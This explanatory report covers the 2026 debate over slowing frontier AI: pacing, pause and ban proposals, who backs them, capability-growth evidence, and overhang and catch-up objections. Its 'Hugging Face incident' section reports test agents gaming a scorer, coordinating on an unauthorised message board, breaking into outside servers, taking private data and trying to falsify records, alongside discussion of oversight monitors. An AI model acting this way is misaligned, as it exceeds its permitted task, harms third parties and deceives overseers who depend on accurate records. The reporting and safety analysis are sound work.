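# Should frontier AI development slow down? The arguments, and the response from China

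## What does slowing frontier AI mean, and who has asked for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several Chinese firms compete with them. In 2026 the heads of some of the American companies began saying publicly that these models were improving faster than anyone could make them safe, and that development should slow down. President Donald Trump refused, saying that China would benefit, and China's foreign ministry raised separate objections.

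"Slowdown" has referred to at least four proposals in this debate. They differ in what would stop, what would continue and who would enforce the rule, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to another. For example, one proposal would ban building machines far more capable than people, while another would add a few months of safety work between one model and the next.

### The basic terms

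An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. It makes predictions about huge amounts of text and other data, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights after each error. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining, in which a language model acquires its foundational abilities, as the longest and most expensive stage. Later stages include reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Training the model and running it for users both require compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply.

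Governments can control compute more easily than other parts of AI development, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. American export controls limit sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Two practices make it harder to keep capabilities in one place. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. The other is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and cannot recall them afterwards. People were already arguing over both in the summer of 2026, when the software developer Simon Willison recorded a demand for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and an assurance that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

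Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the urgency about it comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It is "full" when no human takes part. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes the partial version that already exists, in which models write software, analyse experiments and help to develop later models while people stay in charge. If the human share of the work shrinks enough, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last.

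### Four proposals under one name

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would keep building new models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Enforcement would change in stages. At first, a company would bind itself and let inspectors check that it complies. Later, an industry agreement with government support would bind companies in democratic countries. Finally, governments would try to bind each other.

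A conditional pause stops the training or release of a model that fails a safety requirement until the developer can meet it. It can serve as an emergency measure within a pacing plan. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, favoured such a rule in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He wanted individual laboratories to halt frontier training and other capabilities work whenever they could not meet testing and safety standards. Competitors that meet the standards carry on, and safety research continues everywhere. Amodei included a version of this rule in the legislative outline he published at the end of November. Mynavi News reports that his outline would let public authorities block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards fell short of the standard for its level of ability.

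A fixed-term moratorium instead stops development for a set period. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was published in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not seek to ban AI research as a whole or the use of systems already on the market. The signers hoped that companies would agree to stop, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. They also wanted the pause to be "verifiable", but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how anyone would verify it.

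Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement want a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Work on less capable AI could continue, and the institute's release mentioned AI tools that help people flourish. The one-sentence statement includes no named enforcer, no definition of where superintelligence begins and no way to measure consensus or public support.

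The ban also places the burden of proof differently from a conditional pause, which lets a company build unless its model fails a test. Under the ban, nobody may build superintelligence until both scientists and the public agree to it, however well a company's safety work is going.

### The calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

More than 30,000 people signed the letter of March 2023, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no company stopped. Max Tegmark, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to halt the work. He said executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

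The Future of Life Institute also released the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. Its unusually varied signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, whereas the 2023 letter had called for a temporary pause. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and later listed 134,015.

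Both documents came mostly from outside the companies, but that changed in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic called on the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than humans can understand or control them, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Because no tools exist for slowing everyone together, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

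The letter asked for the means to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz thought this distinction was the letter's main achievement, because people could sign whether or not they believed it was time to slow down. He complained that many opponents responded as if the signers had demanded an immediate halt.

An early copy of the letter had 1,171 names, and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Musk's xAI was notably absent. The signers were a small share of each company's workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

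The signers also disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. OpenAI's Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies fear the automation of AI research, but much weaker evidence that they want any particular remedy.

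Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a letter on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

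Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons, the acceleration of recursive self-improvement and a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His plan has three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, independent inspectors with employee-like access, the standing to check its safety practices and report incidents.
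2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for its rivals. Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. The developer Manton Reece (2026) reproduced the message in *Pacing the frontier* and remarked that the two men seldom agree. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also gave his support, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.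 These endorsements were more limited than the headlines implied. Outlook India observed that Altman had accepted the principle and the evaluators, while Musk had backed the argument without endorsing any specific policy.

Trump answered within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 14 September that he had told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." That day he also telephoned Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the alarm "a hoax". Huang also regards the risks as overblown. Trump's case was partly about China and partly legal. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* describes a social media post in which he argued that Washington already had ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. David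 Sacks, his former AI adviser, made a narrower argument. He did not object to a company choosing to slow its own work, but he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

After Trump's remarks, the administration and AI companies reached the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later credited it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's Pachocki published an essay on 22 November calling for shared measures of AI progress. Eight days later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic set out proposals within hours of each other.

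Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and outlined five principles for American legislation. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

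In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which amounts to a conditional pause for any developer that cannot. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A score of ten means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word is the same as if there were ten equally likely choices, and a lower score is better. They did not say who would set the limits or enforce them. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post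 quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Some critics find all of this too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, called the employees' letter "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as widely as experts disagree about the chance that AI destroys civilisation, the authorities would close the bridge at once. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain a system once recursive self-improvement had begun in earnest, so extra time would help only if people used it to avoid building such a system. Mowshowitz found Soares too harsh on the letter, but he also criticised Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the safety standard that the company hopes its rivals will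 adopt "woefully inadequate" and argues that Anthropic, by staying at the front to set that standard, also pushes them to build faster.

### Who holds which position

| Position | Who holds it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Trump; Huang; Sacks, who accepts that a company may slow itself | Keep the American lead, with no new rules to slow development |
| Build the means to slow, decide later | Signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, who differ on whether to use them | US support for an international effort to develop the tools |
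| Pace development now | Amodei; Altman; Hassabis, Musk and Nadella in general terms | Slower capability gains, with outside checks |
| Halt when safeguards fall short | Amodei, through public authorities; Altman and Brockman, with no enforcer named; Mowshowitz | No further progress for a developer until it meets the standard |
| Fixed-term moratorium | Signers of the 2023 letter, including Musk and Wozniak | At least six months without training above the level of GPT-4 |
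| Ban on superintelligence | Signers of the 2025 statement, including Hinton, Bannon and Prince Harry | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Pacing as proposed does too little | Soares; Mowshowitz, who still supports the employees' request | For Soares, not building self-improving superintelligence; for Mowshowitz, a much higher safety standard |

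## Why would slowing down make AI safer?

Amodei's argument for slowing down, much of which the employees' letter shares, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capabilities of AI models are growing faster than developers' means of controlling them.
2. Above some level of capability, that gap becomes dangerous.
3. Developers can use extra time before models reach that level to make them safer.
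4. Therefore developers should slow the growth of capabilities.

Someone who believes that the danger grows with capability and that safety work takes time can accept this argument, even if they don't believe that today's models are dangerous or that a catastrophe is likely.

### How fast capabilities are growing

One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can finish alone. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tracks how long a skilled person would need for tasks a model completes half the time. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024 a version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later the figure was about an hour and a half,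 and a year after that it was 12 hours. A still newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed at least 16 hours, but METR had too few longer tasks to establish its limit.

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build (an invented figure) and capability doubles every 4 months. Capability would then double three times, growing eightfold, before the safeguard was ready. If capability instead doubled every 8 months, it would grow only about 2.8 times (2 to the power of 1.5) in that year. It would take 24 months to grow eightfold, so developers would have an extra year before they faced models of that strength.

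The illustration assumes that the safeguard takes 12 months whatever else happens. If AI tools sped up safety work as much as they speed up capability research, the safeguard would take less time and the gap might never open. In addition, task length measures success at software work, which is only loosely related to how much harm a model could do.

Progress in controlling models is harder to measure, but Anthropic has published some figures on how it supervises its own agents, which are models that work through many steps by themselves using software tools. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000.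 A second system looks for slower-moving problems afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses misbehaviour, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. The counts do show that people read very little of what the agents do. Favaro and Clark describe a similar problem in software development, where Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

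### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Amodei believes recursive self-improvement has made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, the doubling time could keep shrinking, and a safety plan based on today's pace would soon be too slow.

AI does a large share of the work at Anthropic, according to the company's own figures. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was lower.

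In September Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work.

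Claude is weaker at deciding what to research. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

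AI can do a large share of research work without making the research much faster. In May 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. Anthropic similarly said in its August risk report that AI help made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

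The best outside evidence came on 5 November, after an 11-week METR study of Anthropic. The company gave METR access to information about its training, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that growth in compute did not explain the speedup. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain.

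METR's estimate may be compatible with Anthropic's August statement. Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. This calculation is rough, and METR's interval is wide enough to include a doubling.

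METR also gave reasons to doubt its own figure. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Readers cannot check these points because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

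Whether the process could sustain itself is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without more human researchers, more training compute or other outside help. They model two ways in which better algorithms affect the search for further improvements. The algorithms already found can make the next improvement harder or easier to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which can help with the search. In simplified notation, acceleration sustains itself when:

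a + (b × c) > 1

Here *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms become 1% better, not counting help from AI models. The same 1% improvement in algorithms raises model capabilities by *c*%, and each 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of new improvements by *b*%. The total has to exceed 1 because the rate of new improvements must rise by a larger percentage than the algorithms improve. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. Help from AI models would have to bring the total above 1.

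To check this condition against the available data, Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the score made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since developers began using coding agents. They therefore think that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though the gain has been growing and could reach the threshold soon. It could also stop growing if AI research runs short of human judgement, computing power for experiments or good data.

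This finding weakens the most alarming version of Amodei's first reason, but not the premise that capabilities are advancing faster than developers' ability to control them. If capability doubles every four months, a developer whose safeguards take a year to build has a problem, even if most of the progress comes from human researchers and new chips. Self-sustaining acceleration would leave even less time to react. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, partly because outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish.

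### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's second reason for slowing down, began during ExploitGym, a set of tests OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could break into software. In each test, the agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI did not apply all the safeguards it uses for released products, because it wanted to learn what the models could do. Some of the tests may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

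OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and nearly all the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

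The agents had quickly found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. As part of this effort, the agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in.

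The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, a day after a security alert. The agents gained nothing in the tests from this, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how they obtained the flags.

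Accounts of the motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for test answers, and in August OpenAI still described looking up solutions online as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The difference affects safety because developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe, and protecting the answers better would not stop a model from cheating on the test in other ways. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, more mildly described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do.

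Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group. The reports support part of that description. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, but they often had little of their budget left and so had less to lose. OpenAI also found agents that got in each other's way, refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent decided that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent told it to "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, and thinks this training led to the unauthorised communication.

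The independent investigation had important limits. OpenAI agreed its scope with the investigators, could remove non-public information from the report and did not let them run the main model involved. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of this material, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

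That difficulty is strong evidence that developers are losing the ability to supervise their models. To review a few days of agent activity in the time they had, skilled investigators needed help from an AI that they did not fully trust.

The incident is weaker evidence that the gap will become catastrophic. It caused little economic damage, and Amodei was worried about more capable agents behaving the same way. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a personal judgement, and it assumes that safeguards will not improve much in the meantime. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym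 tests.

The protections did not help in July because OpenAI had not applied them to its internal tests. Other developers could make the same mistake, since they also test new models internally before release. Rules that apply only to released products would therefore miss some of the danger.

Market pressure may miss it as well. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, pointed out that the agents attacked third parties. OpenAI's customers were not the victims, so they had little reason to leave. Sinha also noted a weakness in arguments like Amodei's. A large enough catastrophe can justify almost any delay, and the people asking for the delay also estimate the catastrophe's size.

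OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence and added that this might be the last one. Nobody has shown at what level of capability an incident like this would become a disaster, so someone who accepts the second premise has to decide how much caution is worthwhile without knowing that level.

### What developers could do with more time

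Amodei thinks extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because that year's models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all of these things, so researchers can observe the failures they need to prevent. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time to advance alignment.

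The Hugging Face incident supports his claim that today's models are worth studying. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded some of it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common. Researchers could not have learned this from the chatbots of early 2023, which did not work in groups for days at a time.

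Researchers could use extra time to find out exactly what causes such behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. Developers could go further by removing parts of the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour changes. Six days at OpenAI was far too short for this work.

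Developers could also spend the time changing how they train their models. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their original task. It is also isolating its test systems more strictly and automatically monitoring the written reasoning its most capable models produce as they work. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the monitor's most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

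There is some evidence that this work helps. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from that incident, so the system may do less well against a problem nobody has seen before. The system also depends on models writing down what they intend to do. The agents in July tried to falsify records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

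Some of these failures needed more care, and extra months alone would not have fixed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One team had noticed the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know about it. OpenAI already had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. A company can be this careless at any speed, but a slower schedule would give staff more time to follow up on what they notice.

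AI itself might do much of the safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, since people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The aim was to use only the weak supervisor and close as much as possible of the gap between its own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

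Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. With invented scores of 60 for the lower result and 80 for the higher one, the human researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

This is the best evidence that a modest amount of time could produce a lot of safety research, but the case was favourable because people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. Many safety problems are harder to score. For example, researchers have no agreed test of whether a model would behave well in a situation it has never encountered. The same kind of automation also speeds up work on capabilities, so it improves safety only if developers use enough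 of it for safety research.

In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work, and the share was about 12% for research carried out by AI. The company considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Still, if a developer released models more slowly without changing how it divides its resources, most of the extra compute would go into making the next model more capable. When OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, it moved staff to safety, security and alignment work, which is closer to what Amodei's argument requires.

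Mowshowitz doubts that time and good practice would be enough. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that careless developers can make the risks much worse. But he thinks Amodei has mostly asserted, rather than argued, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks from far more capable AI very small. The evidence so far cannot settle this disagreement, because all of it comes from models that people can still stop and study. It supports the view that time spent on current failures reduces the risk from the next few generations of models, but it is a much weaker guide to superintelligence.

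Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people could die because of a delay of a year or two. This is one reason he wants to slow development instead of stopping it. Favaro and Clark also think slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but they warn that everyone could end up less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

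## Could slowing down fail to reduce the risk?

A slowdown makes AI safer only if developers reach dangerous capabilities later than they otherwise would and prepare better in the meantime. Some critics doubt that it would delay those capabilities, because progress might build up and arrive quickly once the slowdown ends, or move to other companies. Others doubt that developers would be better prepared, or think the harms of delay would outweigh the benefits. People who want development to stop altogether argue that a modest slowdown would achieve too little.

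### Stored-up progress

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) explains the first worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chip makers would keep improving their hardware during the ban, so developers could train new systems with far more compute as soon as it ended. Capabilities might then rise very quickly. Researchers call this stored-up compute a hardware overhang.

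A reader commenting on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimated how much more compute the same money would buy after a three-year pause. If three generations of Nvidia's graphics chips appear during the pause, each four times as good as the last, it would buy 64 times as much (4 × 4 × 4).

Capabilities would not rise 64-fold, because research speeds up by less than the compute behind it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers an economic model of the relationship. It covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for capability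 research doubles the speed of that research. For a laboratory at the start of the period, his equations imply the following:

| Policy | Months until the final level | Speed through each level of capability |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 18 | Normal |
| One-year pause, then the usual share of compute for capability research | About 23 | Twice as fast at first, a third faster at the end |
| No pause, but half the usual share throughout | About 22 | 30% slower at first, 10% slower at the end |
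| One-year pause, then the original schedule | 30 | Normal |

A one-year pause with no limit afterwards delays the final level by only about five months, and the laboratory then rushes through every level on the way. Halving the research share causes a similar delay but gives researchers more time at each level, so pacing can avoid the jump that a full stop risks.

A pause can also avoid the jump if the rules still limit the laboratory's speed when the pause ends. In the last row, compute has quadrupled, so the laboratory can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The overhang then becomes an advantage, because the laboratory can use the rest for safety research.

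All this assumes that compute keeps growing during the pause. The post itself disputes this, arguing that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, factories, research and supporting infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. That argument is stronger for a long pause than a short one. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and the largest data centres can take four or five. Much of the hardware that would arrive during a short pause is therefore already on order. But a short pause also leaves little time for extra compute to accumulate. At Gan's growth rate, Anthropic's six-week postponement would leave it with about 17% more compute than it had at the start.

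History is a limited guide here. Heninger looked for other technologies that had jumped ahead in this way and concluded there were none. A commenter on his post later found a probable exception in the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps another in the Italian navy, but none among the other great powers. A reader of AI Impacts, a research group, objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper anyway. The current boom fits that view. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes it partly to chip factories that could easily switch to AI hardware, and estimates that the world's supply of AI compute has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

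Algorithmic progress could also build up while compute is limited. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that developers short of compute would look harder for efficient methods, and that some of these methods would also work at larger scale once the limits ended. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested part of this idea by checking how many past innovations had needed more compute than various caps would allow. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

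A pause may also do political harm. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) warns that when nothing alarming happens for a while during a natural plateau, politicians relax and start to distrust the people who warned them, even as cheaper compute accumulates. His warning also applies to deliberate pauses.

Stored-up progress is a serious problem for a fixed-term moratorium like the one proposed in 2023, if it simply expires, but a much smaller problem for a rule that slows development continuously.

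### Other developers catching up

If only careful developers slow down, less careful ones may take the lead. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how rivals can use every week that a company holds back to release something better and attract its customers, investors and researchers. The company's slowdown would then speed up its competitors. Some of those competitors may release open-weight models, and nobody can make users keep the safeguards on them.

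Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a global halt, so they cite the risk of development moving elsewhere as a reason to include every country. They think even an agreement between the United States and China would fail, probably within a couple of years, if nobody enforced it in other countries.

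Followers may also slow down when a leader does, because they benefit from its work. They can train on its outputs, copy methods it has already proved and hire people who know how it works. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. Any developer behind the frontier can benefit in the same way, so it will find progress harder as it approaches a leader that has stopped.

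*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. But the model's settings were chosen to make catching up take 12 months, so this result is closer to an assumption than a finding.

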